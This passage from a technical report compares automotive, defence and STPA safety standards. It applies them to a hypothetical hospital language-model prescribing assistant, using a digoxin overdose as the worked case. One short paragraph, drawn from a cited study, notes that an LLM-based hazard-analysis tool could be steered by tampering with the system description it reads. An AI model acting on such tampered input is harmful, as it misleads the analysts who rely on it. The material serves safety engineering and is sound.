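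SOTIF analysis looks for **functional insufficiencies**. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in the specification, such as a rare road sign the designers never considered. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. Either one can have no effect until a **triggering condition**, a particular feature of a driving scenario, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an automatic braking system brakes for a road sign that it mistakes for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign hard to recognise.

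The standard accordingly changes the definition of a hazard. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean course page on the vocabulary, reproduces ISO 26262's wording, in which a hazard comes from "malfunctioning behaviour" of the item. ISO's new definition refers instead to "hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level", so a hazard can extend beyond one item and can arise even if the part that caused it has not failed. One example is a parking brake that engages while the car is driving itself.

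ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, even if the manual warns against it. **Direct misuse** can trigger hazardous system behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city. **Indirect misuse** makes people less able to cope with hazardous system behaviour or worsens the resulting injuries, as when a supervising driver falls asleep. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

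ISO 21448 covers weaknesses in AI algorithms only in general terms. ISO (2024) published a more detailed specification, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. The August 2024 draft has chapters on AI safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in use, and an annex on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. It gives datasets their own life cycle and safety analysis. It also includes work on an **input space definition**, which describes the inputs the AI component has to handle.

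ISO/PAS 8800's most detailed method for deriving requirements concerns supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known correct answers. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), for instance, applies the specification to a component that detects objects on the road. This component has a single task, and a person can usually tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian. A general-purpose model is not limited to one task, and when it drafts medical text, two competent doctors may disagree about which draft is right.

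Several of these documents are due to change. National standards bodies are voting on a draft of ISO 26262's guidelines, Part 10, from October 14, 2026 until early January 2027. Part 10 contains the main guidance on elements out of context, though it is informative only. ISO also plans to rename Part 3 "Product development at the item level". A numbered series of full standards will follow ISO/PAS 8800, and ISO registered the first part, on definitions and concepts, as a new project on October 7, 2026.

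### An item definition for the prescribing assistant

The ISO 26262 item definition is a useful form for a hospital to fill in, although no law requires hospitals to follow the standard. The item here is the configured system, and the pharmacist is outside its boundary. The last column covers a document in which the model's provider treats the model as an element out of context.

| Entry | What the hospital can write | What the model leaves blank | Could assumptions of use fill the blank? |
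|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Draft medication orders for adult inpatients | What else the model will do if a request or a retrieved note prompts it | Partly, by listing supported uses |
| Operating modes | Drafting; drafting suspended when the record system is down; off | Whether long or unusual prompts change its behaviour | Partly, by stating tested limits |
| Legal requirements | Prescribing, medical device and privacy law | Nothing | Not needed |
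| Elements | Model version, prompt and retrieval layer, submission tool, dose-limit checker | What other software the provider runs around the model | Yes |
| Interfaces | Patient record system, doctor's request screen, pharmacist's approval screen | Which facts the model needs, and in what form, to draft safely | Only after tests on prescribing |
| Dependencies | Accurate records, a pharmacist on duty, a stable model version | How much notice the provider gives before a change | Yes |
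| Known failure modes and hazards | Outdated test result, wrong patient, dose above the limit | How the model goes wrong, how often and for which patients | Only after tests on prescribing |

The form improves on the hospital's concept of operations, which relied on doctors to use the assistant only on adult wards. By ISO 21448's reasoning, a request from the children's ward is foreseeable direct misuse, so the software team would have to analyse it. A pharmacist approving drafts without reading them would be indirect misuse.

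Whether the digoxin error counts as a malfunction depends on what was specified. If the retrieval layer's specification required the latest blood test, fetching last month's was a malfunction, and ISO 26262's approach covers it. If the specification required only "a kidney test", the layer worked as designed and the specification was insufficient. If the model instead received the right result and still drafted the usual dose, it did not deviate from any specified behaviour, because nobody had specified what it should do when a patient's kidneys are failing. The general-purpose model will seldom malfunction in ISO 26262's sense. The SOTIF approach fits it much better, because a hazard analysis limited to malfunctions would miss most of the ways the model could hurt a patient.

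The car industry's rating can also be applied to the same error. An overdose of digoxin can kill, so severity is S3. If between 1% and 10% of requests concern patients with failing kidneys, exposure is E3. The closest figure for controllability is 55%, the share of bad prescriptions that two junior pharmacists caught unaided in Liu and colleagues' study. That is far below the 90% needed for C2, so controllability is C3. The three class numbers add up to 9, which gives level C. ISO wrote the classes for drivers, so the letter means little here. But the exercise shows that the hospital can't treat the hazard as controlled just by writing "a pharmacist checks every draft".

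Assumptions of use could supply the entries that depend on what the provider knows or controls, such as which version is running and when it will change. A hospital would benefit from asking for these in writing, whether or not anyone calls the model an element out of context.

The entries about prescribing are harder to fill. A supplier of an element out of context assumes a safety requirement and then shows that the part meets it. The sensor maker can assume ASIL D steering because the sensor is meant for steering. The provider of a general-purpose model has no particular reason to assume a requirement about digoxin, and without one it has nothing to test the model against. A usage policy that requires customers to have a professional review medical output doesn't fill the gap, because it places a duty on the hospital without any evidence of how good the drafts are when the pharmacist receives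 them.

The provider, or a medical software company that buys from it, could assume a narrower job and test one version of the model for it. For example, it might assume that the model will draft orders only for adults, from a list of 200 drugs, with a kidney result less than 48 hours old in the prompt. This would be a proper element out of context, and it would make responsibility clear in the digoxin case, because the hospital's retrieval layer broke a stated condition. But it would be a prescribing element that contains a general-purpose model, and the evidence would not cover drugs missing from the list.

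Even then the assumptions might be incomplete. Engineers who design a sensor know from its physics that heat and vibration matter, so they know which conditions to state. Nobody can derive a similar list from a large model's weights. The model's drafts might depend on the order of the facts in the prompt, or on an abbreviation that one ward uses and another doesn't. A supplier can't warn customers about a condition it hasn't discovered, so the hospital would have to look for such conditions in its own tests and in the orders that pharmacists correct.

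## Scope of supply, scope of analysis and recorded assumptions in Defence Standard 00-056

In British defence contracts under Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor agrees with the Ministry of Defence how much of the surrounding system it will analyse. It then records what it assumes about neighbouring equipment and what the makers of that equipment may assume about the contractor's equipment. A car parts supplier that builds an element out of context does less, because it writes down its assumptions and leaves its customers to check them.

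Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) contains the requirements, and Part 2 (2023) gives guidance on meeting them. A standards catalogue lists Issue 8 of Part 1, dated October 14, 2023, as the latest edition. Contractors may propose other standards, such as ISO 26262 or the American MIL-STD-882E, which has its own procedure for interfaces, but they must make up any shortfall against 00-056.

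The standard applies to products, services and systems that pose a risk to life. Products range from a pump or a digital map to a ship. The standard defines a hazard as an item, event, activity or situation with the potential to cause harm, so Leveson's mountain would count as one. A contractor who prefers Leveson's definition must agree a glossary with the ministry.

### What a contractor delivers and what it analyses

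The **scope of supply** is everything the contractor must deliver, including documents. The **scope of analysis** is the depth and coverage of the safety engineering the contractor must do. Together they form the scope of contract, which under clause 0.12 sets the boundary of the contractor's safety work.

The two scopes often need to differ. Suppose a company fits a new radio to an old aircraft. It supplies only the radio, but the ministry also wants to know whether the radio will disturb the navigation equipment, which another company built decades ago. The ministry can put the navigation equipment in the radio company's scope of analysis and leave it out of the scope of supply. Clause 1.3 provides for three levels of analysis:

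| Level | What the contractor analyses | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | More than it delivers | The contractor integrates other companies' products, or the ministry wants older equipment analysed too |
| Full | What it delivers, including interfaces and related material such as operating procedures | The contractor knows enough about how people will use the product |
| Reduced | Only parts or aspects of what it delivers, such as maintenance | An integrator can handle the overall safety work more efficiently |

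The contractor cannot accept the remaining risk to life at any of these levels. An accountable person at the ministry decides whether that risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which usually means that the expense and effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Narrowing the scope of analysis is safe only if somebody else analyses the rest. Two contractors can each leave the same part to the other, so that nobody analyses it, as can happen with ISO 26262 teams that share a sensor. The standard expects the safety committees of neighbouring projects to compare their scopes of analysis and adjust them where they find gaps or overlaps. The ministry is well placed to arrange this because it usually holds all the contracts.

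### Contractors who cannot see the risk

The right level depends partly on what the contractor knows about the risk to life in service. Clause 1.2 covers contractors who understand that risk and can design for it. It also covers contractors who have no visibility of the risk and must instead give information to the people responsible for it.

The Ministry of Defence's guidance illustrates this with an off-the-shelf winch. The maker knows that the winch can trap hands, that it can lock or stick, and how much it can lift, but not whether a navy will use it to pass stores between ships or to lower a lifeboat. A winch that sticks while moving a crate is a nuisance, but it could be fatal if it sticks while lowering a lifeboat from a burning ship.

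The maker therefore records the hazards, failure modes and load limits in an **information set safety summary**, written for whoever builds the winch into a larger system. The lifeboat system's builder assesses the risk and might fit a guard to protect people's hands. The lifeboat system may be the only one that needs a safety case report, and the winch's summary would be one of the supporting documents. A separate **command summary** gives the officer in charge the essential safety information for using the system.

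This division of work relies on the standard's definition of a failure mode as an unintended behaviour that "could be hazardous in the broader system context". The winch maker has to report that the winch can stick, but doesn't have to estimate how many deaths this might cause.

### The duties at the boundary

Clause 5.7.2 requires the contractor to define what it is supplying and the intended application, including the boundaries, the environment and any known neighbouring systems, "whether extant or planned". Planned systems matter because military equipment can stay in service for decades. Under clause 5.7.4, the contractor keeps this definition up to date throughout the contract.

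Clause 7.2 requires the contractor to record assumptions. Under 7.2.2, the contractor records what it assumes about its neighbours. Under 7.2.3, it records what other organisations are entitled to assume about its own product, which is close to promising that the product will meet those assumptions. The standard's examples of assumptions concern the strength of an electromagnetic field, the materials in a connector and the delay in supplying data.

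Consider delay. Suppose the maker of an air traffic display assumes that every aircraft position it receives is at most one second old, while the radar's maker entitles others to assume only that positions are at most two seconds old. Both products can pass their own tests. But an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second could be 500 metres from where the display shows it, twice the error that the display's designers allowed for. An assumption *A* is safe to rely on only if the neighbour's guarantee *G* implies it:

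G ⇒ A

Here *G* is "at most two seconds old" and *A* is "at most one second old", so the implication fails.

Under clause 7.3, the contractor then examines the information it has about neighbouring systems, takes steps to resolve inconsistencies (7.3.1), and reconciles the assumptions so that the systems operate safely together (7.3.2). For example, the radar's maker might have it send positions more often, or the display's maker might allow for a larger error. If the radar is already in service, changing the display is probably the only practical choice. The ministry has to agree to such changes because they may go beyond one contractor's responsibilities.

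The ministry can adapt the standard to each contract, and a table in Part 2 shows which clauses it may relax. The table marks clauses 7.2.1 to 7.2.3 and 7.3.1 as mandatory, but not 5.7.2 or 7.3.2. A contract could therefore require a company to record assumptions about its neighbours without requiring it to define the boundary between them. That seems the wrong way round, unless the ministry has already defined the boundary itself.

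Clause 9.1.6 also requires contractors to look beyond failures and consider the undesired impact of normal functions. It describes this as especially important for companies that integrate systems. For example, a radio that transmits as designed can be dangerous if installed next to explosives with electrical detonators. The car industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs without a malfunction. The defence standard covers such harm in a single clause, repeated for failure modes in 9.7.11, and leaves contractors to choose and justify a method of finding it.

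### Assumptions that nobody records

According to a note to clause 7.2, the scheme "will not be infallible", because contractors can anticipate only some of the ways people will use their products. Its stated aim is only to limit the risk of unsafe emergent properties without placing an excessive burden on contractors.

The main weakness of recording assumptions is that people record only the ones they know they are making. The radar's maker may never write down that aircraft are made of metal, because every aircraft its radars have tracked was metal. If the display maker hasn't written it down either, comparing the two sets of records won't reveal it. Drawing the safety argument as a diagram, with each assumption in an oval marked "A", makes recorded assumptions easier to find but doesn't reveal missing ones.

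The standard's main protection against unrecorded assumptions is clause 12.2.2, under which contractors who support a system in service compare its safety case with operating data to see where use differs from what they predicted or assumed. They might notice that the radar keeps losing aircraft with composite bodies. However, the clause applies only if the contract covers support in service, and by the time contractors make the comparison, the system is already exposing people to the risk.

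### How earlier issues treated scope

The ministry published an interim first issue in April 1991 and Issue 2 in December 1996. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how Issue 3, released in January 2005, moved away from mandating specific processes. Suppliers instead had to justify their systems with safety cases, which gave them more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf parts. This probably made scope more important, because an assessor can check a prescribed process against a list of tasks but has to know what an argument is supposed to cover before judging it.

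Issue 4 (2007) had separate clauses on scope and interfaces. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015) explained to staff that, by Issue 6, the requirements concerned "Products, Services and/or Systems". Issue 7 (2017) applied to whatever the "scope of contract" defined, as does Issue 8. The main change in Issue 8 was to replace "should" with "shall" throughout the requirements to avoid commercial ambiguity, so a contractor can no longer treat the assumption records as a recommendation.

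### AI in the standard and in JSP 936

Issue 8 covers AI in its explanatory notes. Clause 9.4.1 requires contractors to trace each safety requirement to its source and back, and they normally trace it into the software too. According to one note, tracing a requirement into the software may be impossible with machine learning, in which case the contractor must offer another argument that the system meets the requirement. According to another, autonomous systems may behave unexpectedly by design. The contractor then has to work out whether an unexpected action was part of the design or evidence against the safety case.

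The note most relevant to boundaries concerns AI in a neighbouring system that passes on probabilities instead of definite facts. In this case the standard places more emphasis on the command summary, which doesn't seem sufficient. If the neighbouring system gives a 70% chance that an object is a vehicle, the receiving system's designers need to know whether about seven in ten such reports are right. The assumption that they are should also be recorded under clause 7.2.2, so that the designers can test it before an officer has to rely on it.

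The Ministry of Defence's principal policy on adopting AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). According to JSP 936, AI always operates within some wider system, so 00-056 is relevant to many AI projects, as is the ministry's software safety standard, 00-055. Analysts of an AI component must report any new hazards to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.

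JSP 936 also gives duties to the buyer, because it applies to the ministry's own staff, whereas Defence Standard 00-056 sets requirements for contractors. JSP 936 requires every model for real-world use to come with information on its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses a model, the person who owns the risk must make sure they have enough of this information to understand that risk, even if the supplier never provided a safety summary.

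The policy also requires staff to define the AI's **operational design domain**, the conditions in which they have shown that it performs acceptably. They must monitor whether the AI stays within those conditions, and it must be shown to behave safely when inputs fall outside them. For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early applications of machine learning use models that do not change during integration and use.

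Whether JSP 936 applies depends on the use. It covers large language models in human resources applications but exempts common office tools when the material produced with them carries little risk. The policy could therefore cover the same general-purpose model in one department but not in another.

Its cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still being developed. Its second part, which contains guidance, was not publicly available in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence AI teams. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as an important indication of the evidence suppliers will need.

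### Assumptions between the model provider and the hospital

In the prescribing assistant, the model provider is in much the same position as the winch maker. Its scope of supply is access to a model and the accompanying documents. It can't see the risk on the wards, so the hospital should expect a safety summary from it, not a safety case for prescribing. The hospital's software team does enhanced analysis because it integrates a model that someone else made. The hospital, like the ministry, decides whether to accept the risk to patients.

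Each side could record an assumption about the other:

- **The provider about the hospital:** before anyone acts on a medical draft, a qualified person checks it against the patient's record.
- **The hospital about the provider:** the model version named in the contract will not change without 30 days' notice.

The hospital's assumption is easy to check. If the provider guarantees customers 60 days' notice, the assumption follows. If it promises only 14 days, the hospital has to negotiate, test new versions faster or suspend the assistant until testing is done.

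The provider's assumption also appears to hold, since a pharmacist reviews every draft, but it would fail if the approval screen showed the draft next to the facts that the retrieval layer fetched for the model. In the digoxin case, the pharmacist would then see last month's kidney result, just as the model did, and would check the draft against the model's prompt instead of the patient's record. Neither side would find this mismatch by testing its own part, because the model drafts sensibly from the facts it receives and the hospital's logs contain an approval for every order.

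The software team can reconcile the two by making the approval screen load the latest kidney result, with its date, directly from the record system. The provider doesn't have to change anything. However, the new connection adds another interface and another assumption, that the laboratory enters results promptly.

The team would find a different hazard by applying Clause 9.1.6. Suppose doctors used to write 40 orders an hour and now request 60 because drafting is easier. A single pharmacist checking them then has an average of 60 seconds per order instead of 90. Every part of the assistant is working as intended, but the pharmacist's check, which both the provider and the hospital rely on, is weaker.

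The scheme suits the provider of a general-purpose model better than ISO 26262's procedure for elements out of context, because the provider only has to report the known ways its model goes wrong and doesn't have to assume a safety requirement about prescribing. For example, it might report that the model sometimes invents a dose when a request leaves one out, as the small model did in the simulated medication test. The hospital can then work out what this means for patients.

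But clause 9.7.1 requires a list of all potential failure modes that might contribute to a hazard. A winch maker can list most of them, but a model provider can list only those it happened to find, mostly in tests unrelated to prescribing.

The hospital also lacks the ministry's bargaining power. The ministry can require the assumption records by contract and put its contractors on a safety committee, but a hospital may have to accept the provider's standard terms. The hospital can still keep both sides of the record itself, using the provider's published documents. Where those documents don't guarantee something, the hospital should record that it isn't entitled to assume it, and then test for it or add a safeguard.

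## Hazards at interfaces in MIL-STD-882E

Contractors who follow the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) search interfaces for hazards, including interfaces with equipment that others made. British contractors working under their country's equivalent, Defence Standard 00-056, deal with an interface mainly by comparing their assumptions with their neighbours'.

The current text is the May 2012 edition with Change 1, which the Department of Defense issued on September 27, 2023. Hales's *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) explains that the change was meant to add requirements on reducing harm to civilians, and none of the edits it lists affects the hazard analyses. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a working group later identified 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force will write a revision F if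 the department approves one.

### The sequence of analyses

Any contractor working under the standard has to consider interfaces, including those with people, when identifying hazards (4.3.2). The detailed analyses are separate tasks, which a contractor has to perform only if the contract names them. A contract that names Task 204 but not Task 205 therefore requires close analysis of each part but much less detailed analysis of how the parts fit together.

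Suppose a company is developing a drone. It starts with a preliminary hazard analysis (Task 202), based on the proposed design and on accidents with similar aircraft. In the subsystem hazard analysis (Task 204), engineers examine one part at a time. They might find that the altimeter can freeze and keep reporting the same height. In the system hazard analysis (Task 205), which is the main analysis of interfaces inside the system, they examine the parts together. They might find that the altimeter reports height above sea level while the autopilot is designed to use height above the ground, so the drone could fly into a hill even though both parts work.

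The **operating and support hazard analysis** (Task 206) covers the people, procedures and facilities that keep the drone flying. For example, a technician might test the motor with the propeller still attached. Such hazards are also common in hospitals. In radiotherapy, workflow failures cause errors more often than equipment or software failures do, according to a professional body's report cited in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*.

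In the **system-of-systems hazard analysis** (Task 209), engineers look for hazards that would not exist if each system worked alone. For instance, two control stations might send their drones into the same airspace. The engineers trace each hazard to the interfaces, data and stakeholders involved.

A functional hazard analysis (Task 208) supports all of these. Engineers describe each interface by its connections, inputs and outputs, and work out what happens if a function fails, degrades or occurs at the wrong time. They also grade each safety-related software function by how much control it has.

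ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 lets the analyst decide whether people are inside the boundary, but MIL-STD-882E, in Tasks 204, 205, 206 and 209, counts a human as part of the system, receiving inputs and initiating outputs. Under these tasks, a supplier of the prescribing assistant would have to analyse the pharmacist even if it drew the boundary around the software.

### From an interface to an owner

The standard leaves the choice of technique to the contractor and the government's program manager. Its task descriptions nevertheless contain most of what an analyst needs for a simple procedure:

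1. List the interfaces. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1) directed interfaces, because what the altimeter sends the autopilot can go wrong differently from what the autopilot sends back.
2. Ask what could be missing, wrong, late, excessive or misunderstood at each interface. Task 202 has a similar list for software commands, which can be absent, inadvertent, untimely or of the wrong magnitude. "Wrong" includes a correct number in the wrong unit, the error behind the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter.
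3. Trace each fault to its next effect and then to the final outcome, as Task 208 recommends. A late altimeter reading may be harmless at high altitude and cause a crash during landing.
4. Assign an owner. Under Task 101, the contractor's hazard tracking system records who is acting on each hazard.

The last step keeps a hazard that involves two teams, like the shared sensor under ISO 26262, from being overlooked by both, though analysts may be tempted to treat it as paperwork. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, researchers had language models look for possible failures in an automated radiotherapy planner. The models proposed 79 that earlier analyses had missed. Only three scored above the high-risk threshold, and all three concerned unclear roles or accountability.

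The owner then chooses a remedy from a ranked list (4.3.4). Removing the hazard by design is best, followed by a design change that reduces the risk, an engineered safeguard, a warning device and, last, signs, procedures and training. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, contractors should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. By that rule, a hospital should avoid making a pharmacist's check its only protection against a fatal dose.

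### Equipment that somebody else supplies

Government-furnished equipment is property that the government already has or buys and then provides to a contractor, such as a standard radio for a new vehicle. The standard also has categories for commercial products and for items left over from other programmes. Tasks 204 and 205 cover them all, so the vehicle's builder can't omit the radio from the hazard analyses just because the government chose it.

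When another company is still developing software for the system, the contractor follows that company's work through each phase and uses the results in its own analysis. If the contractor finds a hazard that the other company should fix, it reports the hazard to the program manager and asks the manager to direct the other company to act. The program manager can therefore decide who is responsible for a hazard when the two sides of an interface are developed under separate contracts.

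This arrangement depends on information the contractor may not get. The tasks list technical data on other people's equipment among the details a contract can specify, but don't mark it as required. A company could therefore have to analyse the radio's interface without being told what the radio transmits. The contractor must also describe the assumptions behind its analyses, but the tasks include nothing like the British record of what neighbours are entitled to assume.

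In the hospital, the patient record system resembles government-furnished equipment, because the hospital already has it and tells the software team to use it. The model is a commercial product. A hospital manager can order the IT department to change the record system but can't order the provider to change the model. The software team will therefore have to own nearly every hazard at the model's interfaces, whichever side causes it.

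### The prescribing assistant's interfaces

With the pharmacist inside the boundary, the assistant has five elements. Adding the record system makes six parts, which gives 15 pairs, or 30 directed interfaces. Each row of the matrix below shows what one part sends to the others.

| From / to | Retrieval layer | Model | Submission tool | Dose-limit checker | Pharmacist | Record system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
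| **Retrieval layer** | – | Prompt | | | | Query |
| **Model** | | – | Draft order | | | |
| **Submission tool** | | Result of submission | – | Draft order | | |
| **Dose-limit checker** | | | Notice of a blocked draft | – | Drafts within the limit | |
| **Pharmacist** | | | | | – | Approved order |
| **Record system** | Patient facts | | | | Latest kidney result | – |

The matrix shows ten interfaces in use and leaves twenty cells blank, but somebody has to check that each blank cell has no interface. The cell from the model to the record system should be blank only if the submission tool's permissions prevent the model from changing a record directly. The cell from the model to the pharmacist may also be wrongly blank. If a draft has room for comments, the model could write "dose adjusted for kidney function", and a busy pharmacist might then skip the check. A fuller matrix would also include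 the doctor.

The next table applies the procedure to three of the interfaces.

| | Record system to retrieval layer | Model to submission tool | Dose-limit checker to pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No kidney result | No unit for the dose | A draft never appears on the screen |
| Wrong | Another patient's result | Wrong drug | A draft above the limit |
| Late | New result arrives after the query | Draft arrives after the doctor has ordered by hand | Draft arrives after the dose was due |
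| Excessive | Years of old results bury the new one | Same order submitted twice | More drafts than one person can check |
| Misunderstood | Filing date taken for the date of the blood test | "Usual dose" taken as the standard dose, not the patient's own | "Passed" taken to mean safe for this patient |
| System hazard | Draft does not suit the patient's kidneys | Draft differs from what the doctor wanted | Pharmacist approves a harmful order |
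| Owner | Software team | Software team | Head of pharmacy |

The misunderstood date can cause harm even when every part meets its specification. Suppose a patient arrives from another hospital. At 9 a.m., the laboratory files a blood test showing that her kidneys are failing. At 11 a.m., a clerk enters the other hospital's results from two months earlier, when her kidneys were healthy. The record system stamps each result with the time of filing, as specified. The retrieval layer fetches the result with the latest stamp, also as specified, and so gets the old one. The model drafts a dose of digoxin that would suit healthy kidneys and is below the checker's maximum.

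The approval screen has its own connection to the record system, but it sorts by the same stamp, so the pharmacist sees a healthy result with today's date and approves the order.

Analysts could find this hazard by asking what "latest" means on each side of the interface, but not by testing each part against its specification. Task 205 also requires them to consider common cause failures, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. The remedy here is for the record system to supply the date of the blood test and for the retrieval layer and approval screen to sort by it. The software team should be responsible for the hazard because it controls both parts that misread the stamp, although it needs the IT department to supply the date.

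The hazard at the pharmacist's screen also arises without a malfunction. "Passed" means only that the dose is below the general maximum for the drug. The head of pharmacy could explain this in training, but the standard ranks training last among ways to reduce risk. A checker that lowered the maximum for patients with failing kidneys would be an engineered safeguard and should protect patients better.

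*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) found comparable problems between the parts of a software tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses. It uses STPA, which concentrates on control actions, but several of the hazards it identifies would fit an interface matrix. The software might fail to log a call to the model, attribute two documents to different model versions, or email a report while validation errors remain unresolved. Replacing the model would not remove these hazards, because they are weaknesses of the software around it. Somebody could also steer the analysis by tampering with the system description that the model reads. This hazard is harder to put in a matrix because the description would still arrive on time and in the right place, and the danger would lie in its meaning.

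### Why free text resists the method

If an interface carries a dose as a number, an analyst can divide the possible wrong values into a few groups, such as missing, negative and above the maximum. The values in each group are wrong in the same way, so a handful of tests covers them, even though the field may allow billions of values.

Free text can't be divided up in this way. *Quality and Variability of Patient Directions in Electronic Prescriptions* describes a prescription format with a 140-character field for the patient's directions. Such a field can hold 27<sup>140</sup>, or about 10<sup>200</sup>, different messages using only the 26 letters and a space. The bigger difficulty is that messages have no order corresponding to danger. "Restart digoxin" and "do not restart digoxin" look similar but mean opposite things. Whether a message is wrong can also depend on its reader. "Usual dose"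 is clear to a doctor who knows the patient but ambiguous to anyone else.

Prescriptions had this problem long before language models wrote any. Even "take one capsule once every day" had numerous wordings, some confusing enough to make pharmacists call the prescriber. In the studies covered by *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists*, the most common errors that needed a pharmacist's intervention came from inaccuracies in the instructions field.

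The five questions remain useful for free text, but some work better than others. An analyst can still test what happens when a message is missing or late, but can only collect examples of wrong or misunderstood messages, because those categories become open-ended. The difficulty grows when several models write to one another. Ten models that can all exchange messages have 90 directed interfaces, and each may carry free text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats failures that emerge from such interactions as a separate subject.

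### What a fixed format restores

The hospital can make one of its free-text interfaces much easier to analyse by requiring the model to fill in a form. The form for a draft order might have fields for a drug code from the hospital's list, an amount, a unit from a short menu, a route and a number of doses per day. Software can reject a draft with no unit, and the analyst can again list the wrong values for each field. *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, a study of models that edit hospital admission notes, recommends checking that the output is structurally valid and stable before asking clinicians to review its content.

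A valid form can still contain a bad order. The small model that invented a metformin dose in the simulated test could have made a valid entry in every field. Requiring a dose may even make such inventions more likely when the doctor's request doesn't give one. The form should therefore offer "not stated" as an answer, and the software should send any draft with that answer back to the doctor.

Experience with electronic prescribing suggests keeping expectations modest. *The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system*, a small observational study, found that complete electronic orders removed ambiguity about the intended dose, but it found no difference between paper and electronic prescribing in how often staff made errors when giving medicines. Some errors occurred because the screen did not clearly show essential instructions. Prescribers also work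 around forms by putting extra directions in the notes field, which brings back the free text that the form was supposed to replace.

The hospital also cannot put everything the model reads into a form. Coded entries are only a small part of most health records, according to *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, and the rest is free text. If the retrieval layer sent only coded entries, the model might never receive a note that the patient had reacted badly to a drug.

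Another approach is to analyse each message when it arrives, as *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) does for spoken-style commands to robots. Before the robot acts, a language model examines the command at three levels (the task, the environment and the user) and checks each for four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential). For example, carrying a hot pan is always somewhat dangerous, but more so with a child in the room. A hospital could screen doctors' requests in a similar way, without predicting every dangerous wording. But the screening model could also misread a request, so the software team would have to add the model to the matrix as a seventh part, which would raise the number of directed interfaces from 30 to 42.

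## Hazards and control structures in STPA

An interface matrix examines the parts of a system two at a time. According to Leveson and Thomas, traditional hazard analysis assumes that interactions can be examined this way and that each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole. They wrote their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for systems in which such assumptions fail. An STPA analyst works out who or what controls each process and how a decision that looks reasonable to the controller could still cause harm, rather than following faults from part to part.

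STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older models treat an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened tank bursts. Engineers prevent the accident by breaking the chain, such as by making the tank wall thicker. STAMP instead treats safety as a control problem. An accident happens when nothing enforces a limit that safety depends on, whether or not any part has failed.

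Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as designed and disabled them. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But STPA is their own method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at workshops held by their university, MIT. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which favours STPA, describes cost as the main constraint on using STPA. The engineering body SAE International published a standard for the method, SAE J3307, in March 2025.

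### Losses, the boundary and hazards

The analysis begins with **losses**, outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. Deaths and injuries usually come first, but the list can also include pollution, a failed mission or a leak of private data. For the prescribing assistant, the hospital might write:

- **L-1:** A patient dies or suffers serious harm.

The analyst then follows Leveson's rule and draws the system boundary around the parts that the designers have some control over. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, engineers can't control the wind and may not control where the nearest city is, but they can control a release of radioactive material. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths it could cause are the loss.

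This separation lets engineers keep a loss on their list even though they control only some of its causes. The plant's engineers must still assume that the wind is blowing towards the city, because Leveson's definition of a hazard refers to worst-case conditions. ISO 26262 lets a carmaker give a hazard a lower rating if the dangerous situation is rare, but STPA does not. As a result, analysts can rank hazards by the losses they lead to but not by how often they do so. A hospital would need other evidence to tell whether a hazard is likely to kill one patient a year or one in a century.

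Suppose the software team, the head of pharmacy and the IT department design the assistant together. They can change the prompt, the approval procedure and the way the patient record system displays test results, so all of these are inside the boundary. Drawing the boundary by control therefore includes the record system, which was outside the boundary under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 because it is an interoperating system with a purpose of its own.

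The model is a less clear case, but it also belongs inside the system boundary because the rule requires only some control. The hospital can't change the model's weights, but it writes the model's instructions, sets its permissions and can switch it off. The ward, the patient's kidneys and the provider's training pipeline stay outside the boundary.

With the boundary in place, the analyst can identify hazards. Leveson and Thomas set three criteria:

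1. A hazard is a state or condition of the system, not a fault in one component or a condition in the environment.
2. It will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
3. It is a state that the designers want to prevent.

"Hydraulic leak" fails the first criterion because a leak is only one possible cause of a hazard such as an aircraft running off the runway. An analyst who starts with leaks may miss the other causes. A release of toxic gas meets the second criterion even if the wind carries the gas away from people. "Aircraft in flight" fails the third because an aircraft must fly to serve its purpose.

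For the assistant, "the retrieval layer fetched an old test result" describes a fault in one component, and "the patient's kidneys are failing" describes a condition outside the boundary. These two hazards meet all three criteria, and both can lead to L-1:

- **H-1:** The ward has an approved order for a dose that does not suit the patient's present condition.
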